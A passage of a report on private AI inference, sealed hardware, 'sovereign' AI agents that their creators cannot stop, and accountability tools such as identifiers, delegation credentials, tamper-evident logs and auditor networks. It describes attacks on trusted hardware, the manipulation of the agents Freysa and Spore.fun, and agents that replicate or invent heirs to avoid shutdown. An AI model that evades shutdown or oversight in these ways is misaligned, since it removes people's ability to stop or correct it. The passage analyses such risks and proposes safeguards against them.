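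The random number stops Bob from reusing a report he obtained before changing the software. The hash of the public key prevents a version of Mallory's attack in which Bob forwards a genuine report from a sealed machine but gives Alice his own public key.

If the measurement also covers the model's weights, Alice can tell which model Bob ran. MeshLLM's users have no good way to check this. But a measurement only identifies the software, so someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is safe, and confirm that the code produces that measurement.

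*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a trusted computer might offer: keeping data confidential, running the program correctly and staying available. Sealed hardware can offer the first two but not availability, because whoever hosts the machine can always unplug it.

### What Alice still has to trust

Alice has to trust the chip maker, which issues the certificates. If the company certified an unprotected machine, or a thief did so with its signing keys, her check would still succeed. She has to trust the software, which could contain a bug or send her records elsewhere by design. A stranger's message can also trick a sealed agent as easily as an unsealed one. She has to trust the supply chain too, because someone could alter the server before Bob receives it or tamper with the tools that turn source code into a program.

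Researchers published several practical attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026. Two of them, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, use an interposer, a small device that fits between a server's memory modules and their slots. The Battering RAM interposer cost about $50 to build, and the TEE.fail attack cost less than $1,000.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the same weakness. The processor always encrypts a given value at a given memory address the same way. If a location holds "yes", then "no", then "yes" again, the first encrypted value reappears, so someone watching the memory traffic can tell that the original value is back, even though they can't decrypt it. Enough of these patterns can reveal a secret key, which is how TEE.fail works. Battering RAM instead makes two addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can access protected memory through the second address.

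TEE.fail is especially serious because, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), it extracted the key behind attestation on Intel TDX, a technology that seals a whole virtual machine. An attacker with this key can sign a convincing report for an unprotected computer, so Alice could do every check correctly and still send her records to one.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also describes a new attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server chips that needs no physical device. The team ran its own code on the chip's security processor and read out the secret seed from which the chip derives its signing keys. A machine could then present valid-looking proof that it had the latest security updates when it didn't.

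*Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites other attacks from 2025, including WireTap on Intel's older SGX technology and Heracles on AMD's SEV-SNP. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the AMD system, lists another attack, BadRAM.

Fixing the shared weakness in memory encryption requires new hardware. Intel's earlier memory encryption for consumer machines resisted this type of attack because it varied the encryption with every write. Until server chips do the same, a machine's location matters a great deal, because an attacker needs physical access to use an interposer. *TEE Anchor* therefore treats guarded data centres as much safer than machines elsewhere.

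Ordinary attestation doesn't show Alice where a machine is, and *Proof of Cloud* proposes a way to show that it is in a real data centre. A cloud company can also vouch for its own machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* objects that Alice must then trust the company's own verification service instead of a hardware proof that anyone can check. For her medical records this is probably a good exchange, since a large cloud company has more to lose than Bob from being caught tampering with a server. But it brings back a central party, which many peer-to-peer designers want to avoid.

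### Companies that seal their own servers

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server's software appears in a public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running that software can read it. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The servers have no remote login for engineers, and they delete each request after answering it. Another company runs a relay that hides the phone's internet address from Apple.

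WhatsApp, which Meta owns, announced a similar system called Private Processing in April 2025. WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption normally prevents its servers from reading messages, so an ordinary model on those servers couldn't summarise them. With Private Processing, when a user asks for a summary of unread messages, the phone sends them to a sealed server that doesn't keep them afterwards. The feature is optional, but the messages in a summary mostly come from other people. Members of a chat can block this use of their messages through a setting.

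Both systems are client-server, but they give users considerable privacy from the operator, probably more than a MeshLLM user gets from the owner of a borrowed machine. Peer-to-peer hosting is therefore not the only way to keep a company from reading prompts, or the easiest for most people.

The operator still has a lot of power:

- It can refuse requests, suspend accounts or close the service.
- It chooses the model, the model's instructions and any filters, and can change them in the next release. The public log makes a change visible but doesn't prevent it.
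- It controls the program on the user's side. Apple writes the iPhone's operating system and Meta writes the WhatsApp app. Either company could release an update that copied the text before encrypting it.
- It has physical access to the servers, which is what the interposer attacks require.

Sealing therefore protects users best against curious employees, outside hackers and demands for old records. If a court asked Apple for a year of these requests, as Wang asked OpenAI for ChatGPT logs, Apple should have nothing to hand over. Sealing protects users much less against a company determined to spy on them, although the company would have to run a bigger risk of being caught.

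The operator, like any provider that stores nothing, gives up most of its ability to investigate misuse. A sealed server could still run a classifier and refuse suspicious requests.

A company could compromise by having the sealed software report how many of each account's requests the classifier had flagged, but not their text. Customers could read the published code to see exactly what it reported. The company could use the counts to find an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests an hour, but it couldn't use them to tell whether the customer was a criminal or a security researcher, because nobody could read the requests.

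### Agents that hold their own keys

A sovereign agent creates the key to its cryptocurrency wallet inside the sealed memory, so no person ever has a copy. People pay the agent through a blockchain, and it uses the money to rent a sealed machine. Some companies run markets where computer owners rent out such machines for tokens. The agent doesn't need a bank account or a person's name to take part.

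Botao Amber Hu, a researcher at Oxford, has co-written much of the research on these agents. Hu and Rong distinguish autonomy from sovereignty in *Sovereign Agents* (2026). An autonomous agent works without constant direction, but its operator can still shut it down, as a company can with an agent on its own server. They call an agent sovereign if, in practice, no single party can end its operation. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on how strongly the machines, payment systems and networks the agent relies on resist intervention. The agent's intelligence makes no difference, so even a very simple program could be sovereign.

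For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people who build or study such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. They recruited interviewees through developers and referrals, so the study is better evidence of why people build these agents than of whether anyone else wants them.

The main motive was distrust of people. Investors in a new cryptocurrency often worry that its creator will suddenly sell a large holding and make the price collapse. If only an agent has the key, the creator can't do this, which makes a promise not to sell what economists call a credible commitment. One interviewee liked the idea of an agent that would carry out a group's spending policy without anyone having to wake at 3 a.m. to sign a payment. Others wanted an agent that no company or government could edit or silence.

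Sealing an agent inside trusted hardware can stop its creator from taking the money it holds, but the model may still spend that money badly. In November 2024, a player persuaded Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund, to pay out. According to Hu and Rong, people had no other way to override its decisions about the money.

### Objections to agents without an owner

Language models make mistakes, and sealing an agent away from its developers also prevents them from correcting it. Hu and colleagues regard this as the central dilemma. A developer in their study described an attack on an agent in the Spore.fun experiment. People kept posting about "Betty's token" in the agent's social media feed until its memory included the false claim that it owned the token. An operator could delete that claim on an ordinary server, but if nobody can edit the agent, the claim stays until the agent happens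 to correct it.

Another developer said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again elsewhere.

The other main problem is responsibility, which Hu and Rong trace through the layers of the system in *Sovereign Agents*. The chip maker can't see inside the sealed memory. The owner of the host machine doesn't know what it is running. The computers that maintain the blockchain process every valid payment, regardless of its purpose. Each party has a reasonable excuse, and the agent can't be sued because it is not a legal person.

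Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, distinguish cases where nobody can identify a responsible person from cases where the person is known but can't change the system. Their example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. It kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison.

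Tornado Cash is a poor guide to AI agents, though. It is a smart contract, a small program that every computer maintaining the blockchain can run. A large AI model needs far too much computing power for this, which is why developers put agents in sealed hardware. The model therefore runs on particular machines, each with an owner.

In their argument about the layers, Hu and Rong also seem to assume that a machine's owner can't stop an agent they can't see. The owner may not know that the machine is running a fraudster's agent, but can turn it off once someone tells them. Finding the right machine and persuading its owner is harder.

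### What Spore.fun and TEE_HEE did

Marvin Tong, of the computing network Phala, created Spore.fun in 2024 as a contest in which agents compete, reproduce and die. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) sets out the rules. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token. If the token's valuation reaches $500,000, the agent can produce two new agents, and token holders vote on what the offspring will be like. Phala, whose sealed servers run the agents, says unsuccessful agents self-destruct.

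The valuation is the latest token price multiplied by the maximum number of tokens that could ever exist. If that maximum is a billion and someone pays $0.0005 for one token, the valuation is $500,000, even if traders have spent very little in total. A few enthusiastic or dishonest traders can therefore influence whether an agent gains the right to reproduce.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the contest as an experiment in artificial evolution. Some agents survived and others died out as the market changed. Agents exploited quirks in the platforms they used, and their descendants began to diverge in behaviour, partly because of what they read on social media.

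Published accounts differ on who could stop them. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong say that even the original developers can't terminate a Spore.fun agent after launch. But a developer in the interview study said the team had added a kill switch, which makes the server stop running an agent if its token's value falls for two weeks. Both statements could be true if the switch follows a fixed rule that no developer can trigger at will. Even so, the team was able to add a rule that the server could carry out, so the agents are less independent than Hu and Rong's account suggests.

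This kill switch is also a bad safety measure because it depends on an agent's popularity with investors. An agent that ran a successful fraud might stay online because its token was rising, while a harmless agent would be shut down if investors lost interest in it.

TEE_HEE was a simpler experiment, meant to prove that no person was secretly writing an agent's posts. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* introduced it as an agent that had sole ownership of its account on the social network X and could send and receive the cryptocurrency ether. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) explains that the agent's passwords and wallet key were created inside an Intel TDX machine, with a timed release that let people recover them later. The developers had therefore locked themselves out only for the length of the run. X could presumably have suspended the account at any point.

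Truth Terminal, a better-known agent, depended even more on other people. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans created a token that was briefly valued at $1 billion. It relied on an ordinary X account, and its creator, Andy Ayrey, considered setting up a charitable trust to hold its assets, with a board to guide its development.

### When the principal dies

An agent that pays its own bills can keep running after the person who launched it dies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this through speculative design, which uses an invented object to think through a possible future. It presents a fictional technical standard, dated February 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir.

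Hu and Fangting begin with the problem that existing blockchain systems identify an owner only by their key, so a dead owner is indistinguishable from one who is asleep. After the owner dies, the agent carries on trading, but nobody checks whether its behaviour is changing. It freezes if it runs out of money, but anyone can restart it by sending more, even decades later. They call such an agent feral, by analogy with a domestic animal that has gone wild.

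They then developed the standard as a contest between defenders and attackers, using language models to help play both sides:

1. The defenders require an heir, who takes over when a registry confirms that the owner has died. If no heir comes forward, a community vote chooses a new owner.
2. The attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and take the agents. They might also kill an owner to trigger the transfer.
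3. The defenders add more witnesses, waiting periods and stricter checks that owners are human.
4. An agent hires people to pass those checks on its behalf, invents a human heir and inherits itself.

This contest doesn't show how likely these events are, but it is a useful warning that each fix brings back an institution, such as a registry or a court, that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary. The standard also wouldn't bind anyone who chose to ignore it.

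A simpler approach would be to give each agent an expiry date. If the sealed software stopped unless the principal renewed it every month, the agent would stop within a month of the principal's death. Someone who stole the principal's key could keep renewing it, but this approach would need no registry of deaths, which could be corrupted, and would not reward anyone for killing. TEE_HEE's timed release used a similar idea.

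### Could anyone stop such an agent?

A sovereign agent depends on many other parties, and most of them can fail or refuse to serve it.

| What the agent needs | What could go wrong | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A host machine | The owner unplugs it, or the computing market removes it | The agent stops, unless another copy is running |
| Valid attestation | The chip maker revokes the chip's certificate | Services that check attestation stop trusting the agent |
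| Its private key | The only machine holding the key breaks | The agent loses its money and identity |
| A model | A provider refuses its requests | The agent has to switch to another model, or run an openly available one |
| Income | Its token collapses, or customers leave | The agent freezes until someone pays |
| Spendable money | The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, freezes its balance | The agent can't use those funds |
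| Accounts and data | X, an email provider or a data service blocks it | The agent keeps running but can do much less |
| The blockchain | The network fails, or its members agree to reverse transactions | Payments stop, or the agent loses funds |

The last of these is rare. Hu and Fangting recall that halting The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, required a disputed change to the whole network in 2016. The others are much more common. One interviewee in the *Trustless Autonomy* study said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or their access to other services. Another said their team controlled whether its agent kept running, and assumed this made them legally responsible for it.

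Earning enough to keep running is also hard for an agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that an agent can support itself only if its expected income covers the cost of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else.

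Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could support themselves for long. They cited a test in which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of freelance projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so lack of income will probably limit them less in future.

An agent with enough money could run several copies of itself. Qu and colleagues note that a group of copies persists if new ones start faster than people can shut down the old ones. But running 100 copies at $1 an hour each would cost $2,400 a day, and every copy would need a host. The payments might also help investigators find the hosts, since many blockchains are public.

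Keeping an agent private also conflicts with keeping it running. In a guarded data centre, the agent is fairly safe from interposers, but the company that owns the building can switch it off. On a stranger's computer, no large company is in control, but the stranger has physical access and might extract the agent's keys. Lui, Sun and colleagues (2024) warn in *SoK* that decentralisation doesn't automatically improve security, because participants protect their machines to different standards. Spreading an agent over more machines makes it harder to stop but also gives attackers more chances to break into it.

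The developers of the agents described here may be unable to take the agents' keys or edit their decisions, and stopping the agents may need the help of several companies. The agents are therefore not "unstoppable", but stopping one could still be slow enough to matter if it was stealing money or attacking computers.

The claim could also become more accurate as models improve. *on the loose*, a commentary on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, notes that the rogue agents did not copy their own weights or look for other computers to run on, but it predicts that truly sovereign agents will appear sooner or later.

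Developers could make these agents much safer by including a way to stop them, while keeping the main benefit for investors, which is knowing that the creator can't steal their money. The sealed software could let any three of five named people pause the agent without giving any of them access to its wallet. If the pause lasted more than a month, the software could return the deposits.

Some of the tools for this already exist. A developer in the interview study described a system in which one person, a group of key holders or a vote can control an agent's updates. The five people could abuse the power to pause, or a government could force them to use it, so this design is less resistant to censorship. That seems a reasonable trade-off for any agent that handles other people's money.

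## Tying private exchanges to responsible people: identifiers, delegation and logs

Being able to stop a harmful agent is of little use to someone who can't find out whose agent it is or what it did. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, gave this problem its usual framework. By visibility they mean information about where, why and how people use AI agents, and who uses them. They divide the ways of getting it into three:

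- **Agent identifiers** tell others that an agent is taking part in an exchange, and sometimes which agent. An identifier can be as simple as a line in the header of a request to a website. It can also link to a fuller description, which might name the agent's user and list its permissions and the results of safety tests on its model.
- **Real-time monitoring** checks what an agent does as it happens, and can block or pause it. It doesn't require storage. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes harmful messages from a chat without keeping a copy of the chat. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit.
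- **Activity logs** record what goes into and comes out of an agent, so that someone can investigate later. They may need to outlast the agent, because some harm, such as bias in a hiring agent's decisions, becomes clear only after a long time.

Suppose a regulator hears that an agent is running a financial scam. If the payments carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the company that runs the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down. More detailed records make this easier but reveal more about everyone else, so Chan and colleagues would collect more detail about agents that do riskier work.

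### When no company runs the agent

A company that runs an agent sees everything that goes in and out. If Alice runs her own agent, no company sees all of this, so Chan and colleagues turn to computing providers, which rent out the machines that large numbers of agents need, and to tool and service providers, such as banks and booking sites, which receive the agents' requests.

| Measure | A company runs the agent | The user runs the agent |
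|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | The company attaches them | The user attaches one, which an independent body could certify |
| Monitoring | The company checks all activity | Computing providers look for very large deployments, and each service checks the requests it receives |
| Logs | The company can record everything | Each service records its own dealings with the agent |

A computing provider could ask a customer who runs thousands of agents to prove that the agents have identifiers and logs. This would miss an agent on Alice's laptop, and probably also a group that borrows its friends' processors through MeshLLM. Services have more influence over these small users than computing providers do, because even an agent on a laptop needs a bank to move money. A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier. The agent might then use the bank's ordinary website and pretend to be a person,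 so the bank would also need to detect this or ask for proof of a human's identity before risky transactions. Neither computing providers nor services would see a conversation between two agents that used no outside service.

Chan and colleagues worry that these powers would harm privacy. Because a handful of companies dominate the computing market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. If banks and shops accepted only agents from certified companies, people would have to use those companies, even if the companies logged far too much or didn't support the user's language. Decentralised hosting would then not be very useful, even though it would be legal.

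They suggest starting with voluntary standards and free software for adding identifiers. They also suggest requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens, and for businesses before private individuals. One of their models is Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free certificates to websites. This model would keep costs down, but Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a domain name, not who the applicant is. Agent identifiers issued after a similarly limited check would help honest owners identify themselves but do little to expose dishonest ones.

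### Giving an agent limited authority

A delegation credential is a signed statement of what Alice has allowed her agent to do, and any counterparty can check it. An identifier alone doesn't show this, even if it names her. Many online services issue access tokens that can limit an agent's powers, but these generally work only with the service that issued them.

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a design for one. In their example, Alice authorises an agent to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The credential contains her identifier, the agent's identifier, the permission, a start time and an end time, and she signs it with her private key. If the agent then offers to buy $40,000 of cryptocurrency from Bob's agent, Bob's agent can check that:

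1. the agent controls its key, by sending it a fresh random number to sign;
2. a public record names Alice as the agent's owner;
3. Alice's credential covers a trade of this size;
4. the current time is between the start and end times;
5. Alice hasn't cancelled the credential.

A failure at any step is enough to reject the trade. In the proposal, the program that controls the agent's wallet on the blockchain also makes the last four checks, so an unauthorised trade fails even if Bob's agent doesn't check properly.

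The example permission sets a maximum size for each trade, but none of the checks adds up earlier trades. An agent could make 20 trades of $50,000, pass every check and spend $1 million. Alice could ask for a running total, which the wallet program would have to keep. A simpler precaution is to put only $50,000 in the wallet.

### Cancelling the authority

Alice cancels the credential by adding an entry to a public list. The difficulty is timing, because a trade may already be on its way. On the blockchain in the example, a new block appears every 12 seconds and an entry takes about 20 blocks to become final. Trades above $10,000 have to wait 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes:

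| Block | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent submits a $50,000 trade |
| 5 | Alice submits her cancellation |
| 25 | The cancellation becomes final |
| 64 | The wallet program makes its checks and rejects the trade |

If Alice waited until block 50, her cancellation would become final at block 70, probably too late. She has to act within about 44 blocks, or just under nine minutes, and could miss that window if she is asleep. The agent could also avoid the wait by making five trades of exactly $10,000. A delay based on the daily total would be much harder to avoid.

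An authority check can also fail because it happens too early. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes a purchasing agent that negotiates for several days. Its owner lowers its limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to a deal above the new limit. Checking again just before the commitment would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would give the owner another chance to stop the deal.

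Checking a central list each time may reveal who is dealing with whom, while relying on a saved copy misses the latest cancellations. UNaIVERSE's tokens involve the same trade-off.

### What a key cannot prove

The first check shows that an agent has the right key. Ramil and colleagues point out that a key by itself "cannot prove which model that entity runs". Alice could register a well-tested model and replace it with an unsafe one the next day without changing the key.

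The design records a hash of the model at registration. But the owner keeps the model's weights private, so outsiders can't recompute the hash later to check whether the model has changed. Instead, they have to compare the agent's current behaviour with its past behaviour. In the example, the agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system allows a difference of three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, so a response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert but one of 230 does not.

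This is weak evidence about the model, because a slow network could cause a false alarm and a malicious model that runs at the same speed would pass. Monitoring more kinds of behaviour would help, but publishing the measurements might let competitors work out a trading agent's strategy. Attestation, which relies on trusted hardware, could tie the key to particular software more directly, but the team left such hardware out so that the design would work on ordinary machines.

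The key also can't show whether a stranger's message tricked the agent into making the trade or whether a thief is using the key, and "Alice" may be a pseudonym. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that their system can link damage to an owner's identifier but can't make the owner pay more than any deposit already set aside. They prove several security properties mathematically but don't report building or testing the system.

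### Registering an agent under ERC-8004

ERC-8004, the standard for agent registries on blockchains, is already in use but establishes much less about an agent. An owner registers an agent by sending a transaction to the registry, which creates a numbered token and assigns it to the owner's blockchain account. The token points to a file that describes the agent and lists the addresses of its services. The owner can also place a matching file on a website to show that the same party controls the website and the registration.

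Bob's agent can look up in the entry which account controls Alice's agent. The basic entry doesn't require Alice's legal name, a spending limit or an expiry date. Owners can also sell the token, so a fraudster could buy an entry with years of good reviews and point it at a different program. Bob's agent should therefore check when the entry was last transferred.

Registration alone is therefore a poor reason to trust an agent, even apart from the placeholders and false reviews that Xiong and colleagues found. Registration would be more useful alongside a delegation credential. Bob's agent could find Alice's agent in the public registry, and the credential would show what Alice had allowed her agent to do.

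### A log that exposes tampering

Credentials show what an agent was allowed to do, and a log is supposed to show what it did. But if Alice keeps her agent's log at home, she can edit it. A hash chain makes edits detectable by using each entry's hash to calculate the next entry's hash.

A toy version shows how this works. Start with the number 1. For each trade, multiply the previous check number by 10, add the size of the trade in thousands of dollars, and keep the remainder after division by 97:

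| Entry | Trade ($ thousands) | Calculation | Check number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 × 1 + 12 = 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 × 22 + 30 = 250 | 56 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 × 56 + 8 = 568 | 83 |
| 4 | 45 | 10 × 83 + 45 = 875 | 2 |

Alice's agent gives the last number, 2, to Bob. If Alice later changes the second trade from 30 to 3, the chain ends in 18. If she deletes the third entry, it ends in 23, and if she swaps the last two, it ends in 44. Bob can tell that the log no longer produces his number, even if he hadn't seen the trades beforehand.

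In this toy example, Alice could hide her change of the second trade to 3 by also changing the fourth to 29, which would make the chain end in 2 again. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find changes that leave the final value the same.

A hash chain still has several limits:

- If nobody else has a check number, Alice can rewrite the whole log and recalculate the chain.
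- If Bob's latest number is the 83 from the third entry, he can't detect a change to the fourth.
- Alice could give different versions of the log to Bob and Carol, who would find out only by comparing their numbers.
- An entry may have been false from the start. A signature on it shows that Alice's agent committed itself to that account, not that the account is true.
- The chain can't show an event that the agent never recorded.

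When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation usually has a record of only part of what happened. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that each sign its own records, and that shared identities connect the records into one history. If Alice's and Bob's agents both record their exchange and sign each other's entries, Alice can't delete it undetected, because Bob's copy will have her agent's signature. But if the two agents are cooperating in a fraud and neither records the exchange, both logs will look complete, and an investigator would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a bank or a relay.

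One way to reduce missing entries is to make unrecorded actions useless. Web browsers already do this with the certificates that link websites to their keys. Since 2018, Google's Chrome has rejected new certificates from public authorities unless they come with proof that they have been submitted to public logs. A bank could refuse an agent's payment unless it came with proof of a log entry. This would work for payments, but not for two agents exchanging stolen passwords, because they don't need anyone else to accept the exchange.

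Logs don't have to reveal private messages. An agent can record a message's hash and disclose the text only in a dispute. It should add a random number to the message before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could identify a short answer such as "yes" by hashing a few likely guesses.

### Reporting abuse from an encrypted exchange

If Alice's agent tricks Bob's into sending a password, Bob has the message that tricked it but may not be able to prove to an outsider that Alice's agent sent it. In a typical encrypted channel, each message has a check value computed with a secret key that both agents have, so Bob could have forged both the message and its check value. This lack of proof is called deniability, and it protects people who confide in someone who later turns against them.

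With a server in the middle, message framing of the evidence is possible through a technique called message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in Messenger in 2016. Applied to agents, it would work like this:

1. Alice's agent picks a random number and combines it with the message to compute a commitment, a value that fixes the message without revealing it.
2. It encrypts the message and the random number for Bob's agent, and sends the commitment alongside them.
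3. The server can't read the message. It uses its own secret key to compute a tag covering the commitment, the sender, the recipient and the time, and forwards everything to Bob's agent.
4. Bob's agent decrypts the message and checks it against the commitment. If they don't match, it rejects the message.
5. To report abuse, Bob sends the server's operator the message, the random number, the commitment and the tag. The operator recomputes the values to confirm that Alice's account sent exactly those words.

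The operator doesn't have to store any messages, and learns only what Bob reports. Since only the operator can check the tag, Bob can't use it to convince a newspaper or Alice's employer. But the details are easy to get wrong. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage showed that a Messenger user could send an abusive image that the recipient couldn't report.

Two agents with a direct connection have no server to add the tag. Alice's agent could instead use its long-term key to sign each message together with the recipient and the time, so that Bob can't pass off an old message as new. It could also include a hash of the previous message, so that someone judging a complaint could ask for the context. Anyone with the agent's public key could then verify Bob's evidence.

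However, Alice loses deniability for everything her agent signs. Anyone who stole Bob's files ten years later could prove that her agent had written a question about her health. In 2019, Nirvan Tyagi and colleagues proposed a compromise in which only a moderator named in advance can verify the sender. The moderator doesn't have to carry the messages, so this would suit a peer-to-peer network, but the agents would have to agree on a moderator they both trust.

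A simpler rule might be enough for most agents, which is to sign requests, offers and payments but not ordinary conversation. Bob's agent would refuse to act on an unsigned request. A cleverly written message might still trick it into acting on one, so the software around the model should enforce the rule.

These methods give a victim evidence without exposing everyone else's messages, but they don't help when both agents are willing parties to a harmful exchange, because neither will report it.

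### Paying a network of auditors

Monitoring could catch some exchanges that nobody would report. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading the monitoring over a network of auditors so that no single company controls it. An agent would need the network's approval before deleting files, sending money or emailing an outsider. The auditors would include simple checking programs, language models and human experts.

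Each auditor puts down a deposit. For each case, the network picks auditors at random, favouring those with larger deposits, and they vote in two stages. They publish a hash of their vote combined with a random number, then reveal both after voting closes, so they can't copy each other's votes. An auditor whose vote matches the result earns a fee, and one whose vote doesn't may lose part of the deposit. Votes count in proportion to deposits, so splitting one deposit among a thousand false identities gains nothing, though a rich attacker could still buy influence.

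The payments reward auditors for agreeing with each other, which isn't always the same as being right. An auditor who notices a subtle problem that the others will probably miss can expect to earn more by approving the action. The network includes some test cases with known answers, which should reduce this incentive but won't remove it.

In benchmark tests, the share of harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4% with the system in place, while the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 67.3% to 71.8%. Costs rose by 8.3% and the average delay was 340 milliseconds. That delay is surprisingly short, since the same paper estimates that an audit by programs and language models takes 7.5 seconds and one involving people takes one to five minutes. If 340 milliseconds is the average per action, fewer than one action in 20 can have gone through even the 7.5-second audit. The results are therefore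 encouraging about checking risky actions, but provide little evidence of how well a network of human strangers would do it.

Privacy is a bigger problem. When TRUST audits a model's reasoning, it divides the text into fragments and shows each auditor only some of them. But auditors deciding whether to approve an action receive the agent's purpose, the details of the action and the justification for it. Someone deciding whether Alice's agent may pay a clinic could learn that she is ill.

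Showing auditors less would also make them less effective. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may miss errors that span several fragments. For example, one auditor might see an agent open a client's file, and another might see it email a summary to a new contact. Each step could look normal to someone who didn't know about the other.

Alice controls the software on her own machine, so she would also have to choose to use the network. A bank could require approval before making a payment, which is the same influence Chan and colleagues hope service providers will use.

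### Making sure that someone could have prevented the harm

If several agents make a decision together, each owner may be able to blame the others. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, try to prevent this through the design of the decision process. They call an agent responsible for harm if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did. A process has "k-oversight" if every harmful outcome has at least k responsible agents.

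Their first example shows how harm can occur without anyone being responsible for it. Three factories take turns to dump waste. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If two factories use the same lake, its fish die. Suppose the first chooses A and the second chooses C. The third now has no safe choice. The second could have chosen B, but the third might then have chosen A, so the second could not guarantee that the fish would survive. Neither could the first, because the outcome depended on both of the others. By this definition, nobody is responsible for the dead fish.

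If one company controls the second and third factories, it can always direct the waste to three different lakes, so it is responsible whenever fish die. The process therefore has one-oversight.

Higher levels of oversight require several agents that can each prevent the harm. If a payment needs approval from both Alice's agent and a second agent run by her accountant, either agent could refuse it. Both are therefore responsible for a fraudulent payment, which makes this two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if k-oversight can be achieved by dividing the decisions among any number of agents, it can also be achieved with only k agents, and they give an efficient method for finding such a division.

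The result depends on what "responsible" means. Under another definition, the responsible agent is the one that removed the last chance of a good outcome, which would be the second factory in the example above. When agents act in turn, at most one of them can do that, so this definition makes two-oversight impossible.

An agent that could have prevented harm also may not have known that it should. The mathematical model lets each agent base its choice on everything that has happened so far, but in a private exchange, the accountant's agent might see only a request to approve an ordinary invoice. Two agents built on the same language model might also fall for the same planted instruction, in which case the second approval would add almost no protection.

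The theorem also treats agents only as decision-makers, and a program can't compensate a victim. Making two people answerable would require each agent to hold a delegation credential from a different person, and preferably to run on a different model. Even then, a faulty agent could block legitimate payments, though that risk seems acceptable for large or irreversible actions. The theorem is a mathematical result, and the paper reports no deployment.

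### What organisations use today

Most organisations don't yet need to connect their agents' logs with anyone else's. The Gradient Institute consulted some online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, and found that few had deliberately built systems of cooperating agents. Many used agents internally, for programming, research or scheduling. Agents that dealt with customers usually had narrow jobs, such as answering questions from a handbook. When several agents were involved, one typically passed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time.

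| Purpose | In use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying agents | ERC-8004 entries, and signed web requests from some agents | Identifiers that link every agent to a responsible person |
| Limiting authority | Access tokens for individual services | The credential that Ramil and colleagues designed |
| Monitoring | AI companies' checks on their own servers | Checks by computing providers on very large deployments |
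| Keeping records | Organisations' own logs, and public logs of web certificates | Joint logs that cover several organisations' agents |
| Reporting abuse | Message franking in Messenger | Reports that only a chosen moderator can verify, without a server |
| Sharing supervision | Rules that require two members of staff to approve an action | TRUST's auditors and k-oversight among AI agents |

The harder cases are likely to come from consumers. Agents such as OpenClaw are starting to use businesses' online services as customers, and their owners don't need a risk department's approval to use them. Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to the agents they host, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer. A business can refuse to deal with such an agent unless it identifies itself, but can't make the agent's owner keep a log.

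## Who is legally responsible when there is no single operator

Identifiers and logs can show whose agents took part in an exchange, but not who is legally responsible for any harm. Responsibility depends mostly on what each person behind the exchange controlled.

Suppose Alice and Bob are friends who live in Ireland and are planning a trip to Japan. Alice has epilepsy, so she sends Bob a hospital letter listing her medicines. Bob's agent runs an openly released model on his home computer and belongs to a peer-to-peer community of travellers. He asks it to find out whether Alice's medicines need a permit. It finds an agent that advises on medicines, run by a stranger called Mallory, and sends it the whole letter. The two machines can't connect directly, so the encrypted message goes through a relay. Mallory then sells the letter to an advertising company.

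| Who | What they did | What they could see |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Gave the agent his email and set its task | The letter, and the agent's log if he kept one |
| The model's developer | Trained the model and published its weights | Nothing after the download |
| The agent program's authors | Published free software | Nothing |
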